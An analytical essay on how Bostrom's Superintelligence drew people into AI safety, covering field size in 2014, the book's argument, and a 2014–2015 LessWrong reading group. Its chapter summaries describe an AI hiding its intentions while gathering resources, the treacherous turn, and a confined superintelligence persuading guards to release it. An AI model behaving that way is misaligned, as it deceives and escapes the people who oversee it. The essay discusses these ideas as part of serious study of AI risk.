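# How Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014) brought people into AI safety

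## AI safety in 2014 and what it means for a book to bring people in

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could happen if machines came to outthink people in almost every field. When it appeared, hardly anyone worked on AI safety, meaning work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, mainly by escaping human control. Ten years later, roughly a thousand people did. People in AI safety often give the book much of the credit for the next wave of entrants. This is plausible but hard to check, because most of the evidence is old forum threads and people's memories of their own reading.

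Oxford University Press published the book in Britain on 3 July 2014, according to EA Forum's *Superintelligence (book)* entry, and in the United States on 3 September, according to Amazon's *Superintelligence* page from that month. Bostrom was a professor at Oxford with a background in physics, mathematical logic, computational neuroscience and philosophy. He told Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, that he had no real target audience and wrote for an earlier version of himself. Still, he wanted to draw attention to the risk, to break the problem of controlling superintelligent machines into pieces that researchers could work on, and to give people a more realistic picture of humanity's future. Those aims were close to recruitment, and by 2015 he was recruiting openly. In his answer to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he called the field "tiny but burgeoning" and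 hoped to bring in top minds from mathematics, theoretical computer science and perhaps philosophy.

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) starts from the fact that humans owe their dominant position to their brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and if machines overtook people in general intelligence, the fate of people would likewise depend on the machines. AI might go quickly from human level to far beyond it, so a single system might get far enough ahead to shape the future alone. Its goals might not match those of people, since high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and almost any goal would give the system a reason to gather resources and remove threats. A machine built to make paperclips could destroy humanity without any malice. But people get to act first because they build the machine, and the book's practical question is how to use that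 advantage.

### The field a reader could enter

Two organisations did nearly all the work on AI safety in 2014. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did mathematical research on how to make very capable AI systems safe. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, studied AI among other large questions about humanity's future.

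MIRI and FHI were both small. MIRI's *2014 in review* (2015) records one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by March 2015. MIRI had a list of open problems and almost nobody to work on them, so it spent most of its research effort in 2014 on attracting people. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records that FHI had a budget of about £700,000 and twelve staff, nine of them researchers. Several of those nine worked on other things, such as population ethics or advice to governments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the institute day to day, named six people, including himself and Bostrom, who had made progress on AI risk over the previous few years.

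The rest of the field had barely started work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge had £60,000 of seed money from Jaan Tallinn, one of its three founders, and some smaller gifts. It had not started its research programmes, and all three founders had other full-time jobs. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run group in Boston, was founded only in March 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a survey of the field by the charity evaluator GiveWell a year after the book came out, listed both groups alongside MIRI, FHI and a new hundred-year study at Stanford, but had financial figures only for MIRI and FHI.

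AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014. That is less than the two main budgets combined, since MIRI took in $1,237,557 in contributions and FHI ran on about $1 million a year. This is probably because the estimate covers spending rather than income and counts only each organisation's work on AI. It also leaves out computer scientists who worked on verifying or controlling software for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The figure therefore covers people who thought of themselves as working on AI safety, which is the right group to look at when asking who joined the field.

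Ten to thirty people seems a fair estimate of how many worked on AI safety in 2014, though nobody took a census. MIRI had three technical researchers by the middle of that year, and the six people from FHI bring the count to nine, some of them part-time on the subject. That count leaves out people who wrote about strategy at MIRI and anyone who worked unpaid. A spreadsheet from 2025 implied that about 50 people worked full-time in the field in 2015, but a reader who was around at the time guessed 30 at most, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high.

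The field was so small that a convinced reader had almost nowhere to apply. About eighteen months before Beckstead's conversation, FHI had advertised a post and found four applicants it would have liked to hire, but it had money for only one. Readers could also get involved through MIRI's MIRIx programme, which helped mathematicians and computer scientists meet locally to study MIRI's research problems. By March 2015 the programme had 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one workshop.

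### Routes that predate the book

The oldest of the common routes into AI safety was through the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the Sequences, his long series of essays on reasoning and AI, to between 2006 and 2009. LessWrong, a discussion forum on the same subjects, also began in those years. By 2014 he was also writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction about a scientifically minded Harry. In a review, MIRI called the story a "surprisingly effective" outreach tool. The same review described a different role for Bostrom's book, which was helping to explain why the field should exist at all.

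Futurists were a second audience. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had made the Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence and transforms human life, familiar to many people. MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, held a yearly Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. The two camps agreed on little beyond the topic's importance. According to a copied encyclopedia entry, doc.surf's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI's researchers doubted Kurzweil's view that superintelligence was imminent. Still, futurists were among the first to notice the book. On 16 July, two weeks after British publication, BillK (2014) pointed it out to a futurist mailing list in a message titled *Superintelligence*. In August an Amazon reviewer wrote that he had been looking for something like it for about 15 years.

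Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them, had young institutions in 2014. Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the careers adviser 80,000 Hours to 2011, the first Effective Altruism Summit to 2013, and the opening of the movement's forum to 10 September 2014, a week after the American edition of the book. MIRI gave four talks at the movement's retreat and summit that summer. Apart from the book, Bostrom had a place in EA thinking through a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying technological progress.

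These routes often overlapped, and the book was part of all of them. Someone could discover *Superintelligence* through LessWrong, get it from an EA friend, or read it with no background and look for LessWrong afterwards.

Other work on the subject was also available. Brundage, reviewing the book in 2015, thought it by far the best, and described the earlier literature as mostly conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. His example of a journalistic book was James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013. In September 2014, Amazon listed Barrat's book and *Superintelligence* as frequently bought together.

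### First contact, persuasion and a change of career

People who call *Superintelligence* a gateway into AI safety may mean that it introduced readers to the subject, persuaded them that the subject mattered, or moved them to work on it. The book can have one of these effects on a reader without the others, so evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Hanna, an invented reader, is a doctoral student in mathematics. She has read LessWrong since 2010 and can recite Yudkowsky's argument about dangerous AI, but she has never believed it, partly because everyone she has seen defend it did so in blog comments. In October 2014 she reads *Superintelligence*, in which an Oxford professor, published by a university press, works through the problem step by step. By the last chapter she thinks the danger is real. She then finishes her thesis and takes the insurance job she had already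 accepted.

The book persuaded Hanna, but it did not introduce her to AI risk or change her career. She would name the book if a survey asked what convinced her, but its influence would be missed if the survey asked only where she first heard of AI risk, because she would answer LessWrong. If a research grant drew her into the field in 2016, both the book and the grant would have contributed, and she might not be able to say how much each had mattered.

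Real readers from 2014 look a good deal like her. One of Amazon's reviewers that August was a professor of AI who had come across the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence as a graduate student in the early 1980s, some thirty years before the book. He wrote that Bostrom approached its dangers from an angle he had never examined in detail. Another reader, quoted in the University of Oxford's *AI* case study of the impact of its research, said the book made them want to change fields and work on the control problem. That is good evidence that the book persuaded this reader, but it shows only a wish to change fields, and the case study does not say whether they ever did.

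### How to test the evidence

Every kind of evidence about the book's influence leaves somebody out. Oxford submitted its case study to Britain's 2021 research assessment, so it had a strong incentive to collect praise. The case study reports more than 250,000 copies sold and dozens of people who said in public that the book had changed how they saw AI risk. Those dozens could be a small fraction of the readers whose views changed or most of them, because readers who were unmoved seldom say so. Surveys of people in AI safety can reach those who entered the field and stayed, but not Hanna at her insurance company. Even *Big Picture AI Safety*, a careful interview study of people in the field, includes no one from MIRI, although many interviewees criticised the organisation.

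Memory is also a problem, because most accounts of how people entered the field date from years later, when the people telling them knew how things had turned out. A famous book is easier to remember than one of many blog posts, and it makes a better story. People disagree even about whether the field had 50 people or 30 in 2015, which should be easier to establish than why someone changed their mind. Records from the time deserve more weight, but a review written the week someone finishes a book cannot show whether their enthusiasm lasted.

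The hardest test is counterfactual: whether another source would have brought people in if the book had not been published. Some of the field's growth clearly owes nothing to the published book. MIRI's two new researchers of 2014, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, joined in April, before the book went on sale. In February, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was already discussing with GiveWell the "paperclip argument" from Bostrom's work. Bostrom's ideas were reaching people through papers and conversation, and presumably would have continued to do so without the book.

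After the book's publication, its effect is hard to separate from other causes. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) attributes that year's growing interest to the response to the book and to a Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference on the future of AI, without dividing the credit. FLI then gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, from a programme that Elon Musk had backed with $10 million. The grants may also explain some of the growth, but they may themselves be partly an effect of the book, since Musk had promoted it on Twitter, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* recounts. Treating the grants as a separate cause could therefore understate the book's influence, though crediting the book with them would require evidence that Musk would not have given the money otherwise.

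The field has grown a lot by any measure. According to AI Impacts, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some programme on AI safety. Part of that rise reflects high salaries at companies such as Google DeepMind, which hired researchers away from the nonprofits. One estimate, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a fair amount of guesswork, is that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers by 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. That is roughly 35 to 110 times the ten to thirty people in the field in 2014.

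An increase in researchers after the book's publication does not show that the book caused it, and the timing weakens the case that it did. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gathers rough counts of technical researchers: about 30 in 2017, about 50 in 2020, and fewer than 100 in 2021. Different people made these counts using different methods, so the exact growth rate is unreliable, but the counts suggest that most of the growth came at least six years after the book, when AI systems had become far more capable and better known. However, the book's influence could take years to appear in a headcount. A nineteen-year-old who read it in 2014 and went on to a doctorate might not have taken a first research job until the early 2020s.

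## What the book asks a first-time reader to accept

To be convinced by *Superintelligence*, a newcomer in 2014 had to accept several separate claims, because the danger follows only if all of them hold. Bostrom supports some of these claims much better than others. The book also assumes things about what an AI is and who should work on the problem, and a reader could adopt these assumptions without noticing. We can't tell from the text who read the book or what they did afterwards.

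### The argument in order

Chapters 1 to 3 are about whether anything could greatly outthink people. Bostrom describes five ways this might happen: artificial intelligence, scanning a human brain and running it as software, biological enhancement, links between brains and computers, and better networks and organisations. A reader who doubts one of these can still reach the conclusion through another. Bostrom expects machines to end up far ahead, partly for physical reasons. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second.

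Bostrom writes in the preface that his argument does not depend on AI being near a breakthrough, so a reader did not have to believe that superintelligence was close. In the expert surveys in his first chapter, the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. He thought the experts had given too little weight to later dates.

Chapter 4 covers the takeoff, the passage from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, though he concedes that a slow one may look the most probable because the agricultural and industrial revolutions took at least decades.

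In chapter 5, the speed of the takeoff matters because it affects whether one project can gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to dominate the world. To estimate how large leads tend to be, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the superpowers raced for in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite. The runner-up was between one and 60 months behind. If a takeoff lasts only days, a project with even a one-month lead finishes before anyone else starts.

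A moderate takeoff could have the same result. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence while its rival was still three months short of the crossover, and could use that time to disable the rival and make its lead permanent.

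In chapter 6, the danger comes from the machine itself rather than the project building it. Bostrom imagines an AI that improves itself, hides its intentions while it gathers resources, and acts openly once nobody can stop it. In one version, which he takes from Yudkowsky, the AI designs proteins, orders the DNA by email and tricks somebody into mixing the vials. He warns readers not to dwell on such details, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could.

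Chapter 7 is about why a machine would want to do this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and his instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal would give a machine reason to gather resources and protect itself.

The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant machine could have a worthless goal. To show that this outcome is likely, Bostrom needs a further claim, which he makes in a few sentences on page 107. He argues that simple goals are easier to code than human flourishing or justice, so a programmer in a hurry to get the AI working would probably pick a simple one. This claim is about how people build AI, and it assumes that somebody writes the goal down.

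Chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?", combines these claims and adds the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak because good behaviour serves its plans, and stops once it is strong. Testing an AI while it is weak therefore proves little about how it will behave later.

Chapters 9 to 13 discuss how people could keep control of a superintelligence, which they would need to work out before one exists. They could limit what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, or shape its goals. Bostrom treats confinement as a stopgap, partly because a superintelligence might persuade its guards to release it, so he focuses mostly on what its goals should be.

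Much of this depends on chapter 4's argument that a slow takeoff is unlikely. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time, and none would be likely to get far enough ahead to dominate. People would also have time to notice and correct mistakes.

### The takeoff formula

Bostrom reasons about the speed of a takeoff with one equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

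Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving the system, whether by people or by the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In symbols, the equation is dI/dt = O/R. Bostrom calls it merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the three quantities. He works through two cases in a box on pages 75 to 77.

In one case, recalcitrance is a constant, k. The system does all the work of improving itself, so its optimization power equals its intelligence and the equation becomes dI/dt = I/k. Intelligence then grows exponentially, as I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Bostrom does not give k a value. If k is about 26 months, the system's intelligence doubles every 18 months, so a thousandfold gain takes about ten doublings, or 15 years.

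In the other case recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that R = 1/I. At first people do nearly all the work, at a constant level of effort c, so dI/dt = cI. Bostrom supposes that the system doubles every 18 months during this stage. The crossover comes when the system's own contribution equals c, and from then on dI/dt = (c + I)I. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months, the second 4.7, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.5. The system is a thousand times as capable 17.9 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value.

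The system improves itself in both cases, so the difference between 15 years and 18 months comes from assuming that each gain makes the next one easier. If each gain instead made the next one harder in the same proportion, the added difficulty would cancel the system's added ability, and growth would be linear. A system that took 18 months to double the first time would then need about 1,500 years for a thousandfold gain. If recalcitrance is constant, the speed depends on the choice of k. A small enough k still produces a fast takeoff, and Bostrom thinks that doubling times of seconds are possible in some scenarios.

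The evidence for falling recalcitrance is thin. Bostrom notes that a doubling every 18 months roughly matches the historical growth of computing power combined with better software. Steady doublings would mean that improvement was getting easier if effort stayed constant, which the box simply assumes. If effort had doubled along with the results, the same history would fit constant recalcitrance.

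The rest of the chapter gives more concrete reasons to expect easy gains around human level. A project whose system ran on one personal computer could buy thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Or programmers might lack only one key insight, and their system could jump past human level when they found it. These gains are real possibilities, but each can happen only once. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post for the online reading group she ran for MIRI, Katja Grace objected that a project would probably have used them up on its way to human level.

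Bostrom is less certain by the end of the chapter than at the start. On page 65 he writes that a takeoff, if it happens, "will likely be explosive". On page 77 he says that nobody yet knows how recalcitrance behaves near human level, and that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely, though a slow one remains possible.

### Assumptions a reader could absorb

A reader could reject the fast takeoff and still come away thinking of an AI as a single agent with one fixed goal, as the book does. The examples on page 107 are machines that count the grains of sand on an island, calculate the digits of pi or maximise paperclips. Chapter 1 has a box on the ideal Bayesian agent, which gives every possible world a score and always picks the action with the highest expected score. According to chapter 7, an agent with a final goal would normally try to stop anyone from changing that goal.

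Bostrom qualifies this picture in several places. He says nobody could build the ideal agent, because the calculations are too large for any computer, but that it serves as a standard for judging real systems. Chapter 10 covers systems that only answer questions, and software tools that might not be agents.

In Chapter 11, Bostrom turns from a single dominant system to a world with many. The prospects for people there are not much better. At about 25 pages, this is the book's longest departure from its main story. Ian Hogarth, in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, picked out the chapter's comparison between people and horses. The United States had 26 million horses in 1915 and only 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had taken over their work. Bostrom also discusses how a single power might still come to dominate such a world later.

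In the book, values are something that people specify and load into a machine. Bostrom writes on page 107 of the goal that a programmer would "choose to install", and chapter 12 is about what he calls the value-loading problem. He does not expect anyone to succeed by writing out a list of human values, and most of the chapter covers other methods, including ways for a machine to learn values from experience or evidence. In chapter 13 he considers having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. All these methods still treat values as a separate part of the system that somebody has to get right before the system becomes powerful.

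Bostrom writes in the preface that "it also looks like we will only get one chance," because an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. His main qualification, on page 64, is that a slow takeoff would let people try different approaches one after another and train new experts as they went. It would also make most earlier preparations obsolete, because better solutions would gradually become visible. This may be the book's most important qualification for someone deciding in 2014 whether to join the field, since a reader who expected a slow takeoff had much less reason to start work so early.

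The idea that a small technical group should solve the problem appears before the argument starts, in the book's opening fable. A flock of sparrows flies off to find an owl egg, hoping to raise an owl as a helper, while two or three stay behind to work out how to tame one. Bostrom dedicates the book to the sparrow who objected to the plan and to that sparrow's followers. In chapter 5, he says that the final breakthrough might come from a small team or even one person, and that private individuals can do most to reduce the risk in scenarios where large players, such as governments, have hardly noticed it.

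The same chapter gives reasons to expect the opposite. Governments would probably try to take over any project that seemed close to a takeoff, and Bostrom allows that they may well end up making the decisions. He suggests that activists should perhaps still plan mainly for scenarios in which governments don't, since their efforts would matter more there. This advice is about where a few people can be useful, but a reader could easily mistake it for a forecast that a few people will decide the outcome. Chapter 14 also covers international collaboration and races between projects, neither of which is a technical problem for a small group.

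The last assumption is moral. In a box in chapter 6, Bostrom estimates how many people could live if civilisation spread through the reachable universe. The energy of up to 2×10²⁰ stars, collected over their lifetimes, would power at least 10⁸⁵ computing operations. Running one human mind as software for a century takes about 10²⁷ operations, so this would be enough for at least 10⁵⁸ lives. Bostrom writes that if one teardrop of joy stood for all the happiness in one such life, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for an almost unimaginably long time. After reading this, a reader may feel that nothing happening today could matter as much.

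The estimate assumes that there are no alien civilisations, and its moral force depends on the assumption that possible future lives count about as much as present ones. Bostrom acknowledges the second assumption in the book's closing lines, where he calls reducing existential risk the main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Chapter 14 also discusses a rival view, that the only people who count are those who exist or will exist anyway. That view favours reaching superintelligence sooner, because people alive now can benefit only if it arrives in their lifetimes.

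The case for concern also doesn't depend on the 10⁵⁸ lives, since a machine that destroyed humanity would kill everyone alive at the time. A blog post, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* (2016), complains that critics misread the box containing this figure as moral blackmail, in which a large enough prize outweighs any doubt about whether it is real. The complaint seems fair, because the box describes what is at stake without multiplying it by a tiny probability.

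Bostrom also warns in the preface that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong" and that he may have missed something that would invalidate his conclusions. But he says the alternatives are substantially worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. A newcomer cannot tell from this warning which points to doubt. The warning also does not weaken the main reason for joining the field, because a reader can expect half the details to be wrong and still conclude that somebody should be working on the problem.

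### How little machine learning the book contains

A reader could finish the book without learning much about how the AI systems of 2014 worked. In the first chapter, Bostrom goes quickly through the history of AI, with a few pages on neural networks and genetic algorithms and a table of game-playing programs. He says he does not want to raise neural networks above other techniques, and he treats them all as shortcuts towards the ideal Bayesian agent. The chapter's main text does not mention deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, although the technique had transformed image recognition since 2012.

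This was partly a sensible choice, because a book mostly about what happens after human-level AI should not depend on the methods of one decade. But Bostrom still had to imagine some kind of system, and his usual example is a "seed AI", a program that starts with modest abilities and improves itself. His machine that reads the Library of Congress is a remote descendant of TextRunner, a research system that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. Bostrom's machine learns to understand text before it reads the library. Today's language models learned to understand text by reading enormous amounts of it, so by the time they could understand it, they had already used much of the material that Bostrom expected to set off a sudden jump in ability.

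Bostrom also wrote in the first chapter that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year, and that at this rate they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. That month, *Highlighted passages from Bostrom's Superintelligence* reprinted his guess under the words "Eighteen months ago". The mistake doesn't damage the main argument, which doesn't depend on any date, but it suggests that extrapolating from past progress was a poor way to predict what neural networks would soon do.

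A newcomer who wanted to do technical work would therefore have needed to learn the techniques elsewhere. The book could give them a list of problems and a vocabulary for discussing them.

### What the last chapter tells readers to do

Chapter 15 is only six pages long and begins with the value of discoveries. Bostrom values a discovery by what the world gains from having it earlier, since somebody else would often have made it later. Much of mathematics and philosophy can therefore wait for later generations, or for machines better able to do it, but people need to solve the control problem before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't do it.

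Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the reading group's post on this chapter, summarises Bostrom's advice that people should choose work that looks good across many possible futures and moral views, and where extra effort makes a large difference. Bostrom thinks two kinds of work meet these criteria. One is strategic analysis, especially the search for "crucial considerations", meaning ideas that could show a seemingly helpful project does harm. The other is building capacity, which includes finding capable people who take the future seriously, creating a network of well-informed donors, and shaping the new field's culture while the field is still small.

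Technical work on AI safety comes after both, in a short list of specific measures that also includes promoting good practice among AI researchers. This is surprising, since chapters 9, 10, 12 and 13 spend about 75 pages on how to control a machine and what it should value. In the last chapter, Bostrom seems to want strategists and donors at least as much as mathematicians and computer scientists, though a reader who went by most of the book would conclude that the field needed the technical researchers. In his 2015 answer for Edge, he was much more specific about whom he hoped to recruit.

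Bostrom ends the book with an appeal, comparing humanity to children playing with a bomb that any of them could set off, with no adult in sight. He calls reducing the risk "the essential task of our age", though he adds that this is no reason for fanaticism and that the intelligence explosion might be many decades away.

The appeal could persuade someone that the work mattered without telling them how to start. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides Bostrom's case into premises. It includes two final premises that connect the argument to action because people in effective altruism often discussed them, but finds that they are hardly in the book. If that is right, convinced readers would often have needed other people to suggest what they could do. Grace gave some of this help in *Superintelligence 29*, where she listed six organisations working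 on the risk, including MIRI and FHI, and suggested that readers could also do independent research or build up expertise in AI.

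## The online reading group of 2014–2015

Katja Grace ran a LessWrong reading group on *Superintelligence* for MIRI from 15 September 2014 to 30 March 2015 (Pacific time), starting soon after the book came out. Its 29 weekly threads hold 1,753 comments. The threads are good evidence of what readers thought of the book, but much weaker evidence that it brought anyone into AI safety, because the participants whose careers are easiest to follow were mostly working in the field already.

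Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, announced the group on 31 August 2014, days before the American edition went on sale. MIRI (2014) presented it as a way to get the most out of the book by asking questions and discussing ideas. The next day, MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser (2014), made the group the first news item in *MIRI’s September Newsletter*. On 4 September, The Kurzweil Library (2014) shared the invitation with futurists in *Superintelligence reading group*, a notice on Ray Kurzweil's site. Grace also invited effective altruists, asking if they wanted to find out whether AI risk deserved the attention many of them gave it.

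These audiences already had some interest in the subject before the book. People who had never thought about the future of AI were unlikely to come across the group, so it probably introduced few people to AI risk. It had a better chance of persuading people who knew the argument but doubted it.

### How each week worked

Grace posted every Monday, even at Christmas, usually at about 6 p.m. Pacific time. The posts followed the order of a preliminary reading guide that MIRI had written, and each covered about half a chapter. Each post opened with a summary with many page references, so that people without time for the whole book could find the important parts. The next section, "Another view", often presented a critic's view, and was followed by notes and a list of research questions that readers could take up, called "in-depth investigations". Grace started the discussion by posting questions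 as comments.

Grace's *Superintelligence 28* (2015) is about collaboration between AI projects. Bostrom models a race in which a team's performance depends on its capability, less a penalty for its safety precautions. Grace pointed out in her notes that if precautions only reduced performance, no team would take any, even without a rival. The model makes sense only if the winner benefits from precautions, since a team that wins without taking any may take over a world that is worth nothing. A team would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a better world if it won, so a race might lead to less safety than people want without driving it to the minimum. The projects she suggested that week included finding out which technologies governments tend to shut down or nationalise, and how much warning policymakers would have before human-level AI.

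The lists partly filled a gap in the book by giving convinced readers something specific to work on long before the last chapter. Grace asked anyone interested in a project to mention it in the comments, but nobody did in either of the last two threads.

The group invited both newcomers and veterans. Members did not need to have read the book, and at least one hadn't. In the first thread, a commenter using the name of Ashok Goel, an AI professor at Georgia Tech, found the step from past economic growth to AI unconvincing, but admitted knowing it only from Grace's summary.

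### The fall in comments

*Reading Group*, an index page on the LessWrong forum, lists each post's comment count and score (roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes).

| Week | Topic | Comments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Past developments and present capabilities | 233 | 43 |
| 2 | Forecasting AI | 109 | 17 |
| 3 | AI and uploads | 139 | 17 |
| 4 | Biological cognition, brain–computer links, organisations | 139 | 14 |
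| 5 | Forms of superintelligence | 114 | 22 |
| 6 | Intelligence explosion kinetics | 68 | 15 |
| 7 | Decisive strategic advantage | 60 | 24 |
| 8 | Cognitive superpowers | 96 | 14 |
| 9 | The orthogonality of intelligence and goals | 80 | 14 |
| 10 | Instrumentally convergent goals | 33 | 13 |
| 11 | The treacherous turn | 50 | 16 |
| 12 | Malignant failure modes | 51 | 15 |
| 13 | Capability control methods | 48 | 14 |
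| 14 | Motivation selection methods | 28 | 9 |
| 15 | Oracles, genies and sovereigns | 30 | 11 |
| 16 | Tool AIs | 38 | 12 |
| 17 | Multipolar scenarios | 38 | 9 |
| 18 | Life in an algorithmic economy | 52 | 10 |
| 19 | Post-transition formation of a singleton | 35 | 12 |
| 20 | The value-loading problem | 21 | 9 |
| 21 | Value learning | 33 | 12 |
| 22 | Emulation modulation and institutional design | 11 | 13 |
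| 23 | Coherent extrapolated volition | 98 | 15 |
| 24 | Morality models and "do what I mean" | 47 | 13 |
| 25 | Components list for acquiring values | 12 | 11 |
| 26 | Science and technology strategy | 21 | 14 |
| 27 | Pathways and enablers | 21 | 15 |
| 28 | Collaboration | 21 | 13 |
| 29 | Crunch time | 27 | 14 |

The first five weeks of discussion drew 734 comments, or 42% of the total, and the last five drew 102, or 6%. The first eight weeks drew more than half of the comments, before the group had discussed why a machine might harm people.

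The decline was uneven. Week 23 had 98 comments, the most since week 5. It covered coherent extrapolated volition, the idea in chapter 13 of letting a machine work out what people would want if they were better informed. Week 24, also on what a machine should value, had 47. The eight weeks on types of AI system and ways of controlling them (13 to 16, 20 to 22 and 25) averaged 28. Members may have preferred arguing about ethics to arguing about engineering, though one long quarrel could also produce a peak. If they did prefer ethics, that matters because MIRI most needed people to work on the technical problems.

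The number of comments is a poor guide to the number of readers. The first week's thread, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (KatjaGrace, 2014), has 233 comments from 45 named accounts and a few anonymous ones. Grace wrote 43 of the comments, and NxGenSentience and cameroncowan wrote 36 between them, so three people wrote about a third of the total. A few comments were posted well after that week.

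People who read without commenting are hard to track, but the posts' scores suggest that many stayed. In weeks 2 to 5, the posts averaged 125 comments and a score of 17.5. In the last five weeks, they averaged 20 comments (down 84%) and a score of 13.4 (down 23%). This is weak evidence, because people can vote for a post without reading it, and can vote months later. But it fits a remark in the last thread, *Superintelligence 29*, where a member said they had had nothing to add but had found the summaries and the other views useful.

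### Who took part

Some of the most active members of Grace's first thread were established figures. Muehlhauser wrote seven comments, including the highest-rated one, in which he praised the fable of the sparrows. He later worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker in the field. Paul Christiano, a doctoral student in computer science who had already worked with MIRI, wrote eight comments. He later led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want. Grace was already involved with AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that she later led. The book did not bring any of the three into AI safety.

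Miles Brundage wrote the critical commentary for week 28 in the same year that he reviewed *Superintelligence*, and he later worked on AI policy at FHI and OpenAI. He was clearly thinking hard about the book not long before he took those jobs. But anyone who publishes a review of a book on AI risk already has some interest in the subject, so his part in the group does not show how much the book added to his interest.

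Other members knew AI well but did not work on its safety. Phil Goetz said he had a doctorate in AI and had taught a course on it. Another member, passive_fist, had run algorithms on a D-Wave machine, an early commercial quantum computer, and thought more general quantum computers were too far off to affect the development of AI.

A few members look like newcomers. When Grace asked what people wanted to learn more about, kgalias listed four terms from the chapter: backpropagation, Bayesian network, maximum likelihood and reinforcement learning. These are basic ideas in machine learning, and someone who had to look them up was not yet ready to do technical research. VonBrownie had just finished James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, so *Superintelligence* was at least their second book on AI risk. A third member, shullak7, found the role of language in intelligence "really interesting" and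 wanted to read more about it.

Any of these people could have gone on to work in AI safety. Most members used pseudonyms, so it is hard to connect a comment from 2014 with someone who joined the field under their own name a few years later. The group may therefore have brought people into the field whom we cannot count from the threads.

### What the members argued about

In Grace's first thread, a member called gallabytes praised the fable of the sparrows who plan to raise an owl as a clean introduction to AI risk, even for someone who had read nothing on the subject. Gallabytes then informally tested this by asking some acquaintances to read the fable, and reported that most of them did not come close to the intended message, even when they knew the book's title. They were more likely to think it was about the "futility of subjugating nature to humanity's whims". Gallabytes found this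 worrying for anyone who wanted to explain AI risk to ordinary people.

This was a casual test on an unknown number of people, who saw the fable without the chapters that explain it. But it is a useful check on readers who already knew what the owl stood for and could easily overestimate how much a stranger would understand. Six months later, a commenter on *Superintelligence 29* asked whether anyone knew of a good short summary of the case for caring about AI risk. Someone replied that it was surprising none existed, and hoped everyone who noticed would write one.

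The fable also started an argument about whether anybody could do useful safety research before dangerous AI existed. John_Maxwell thought the sparrows would do better to raise young owls, experiment on them, and commit to killing each one before it grew too large. He compared studying owl control without an owl to studying zoology without animals. Muehlhauser doubted that every sparrow would be so cautious. He also pointed out that Alan Turing learned a lot about computers before any existed, and that NASA analyses a Mars rover at length without being able to test it on Mars. Gallabytes added that people build an AI from scratch, so if all goes well it will be "born tamed".

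Muehlhauser's examples show that early research is possible, but AI in 2014 was a harder case. Turing had an exact definition of the machine he was studying, and NASA knows a great deal about Mars, whereas nobody knew what kind of system the first human-level AI would be. The treacherous turn, which the group reached in week 11, is a problem for Maxwell's plan, because a young AI might only be pretending to be tame.

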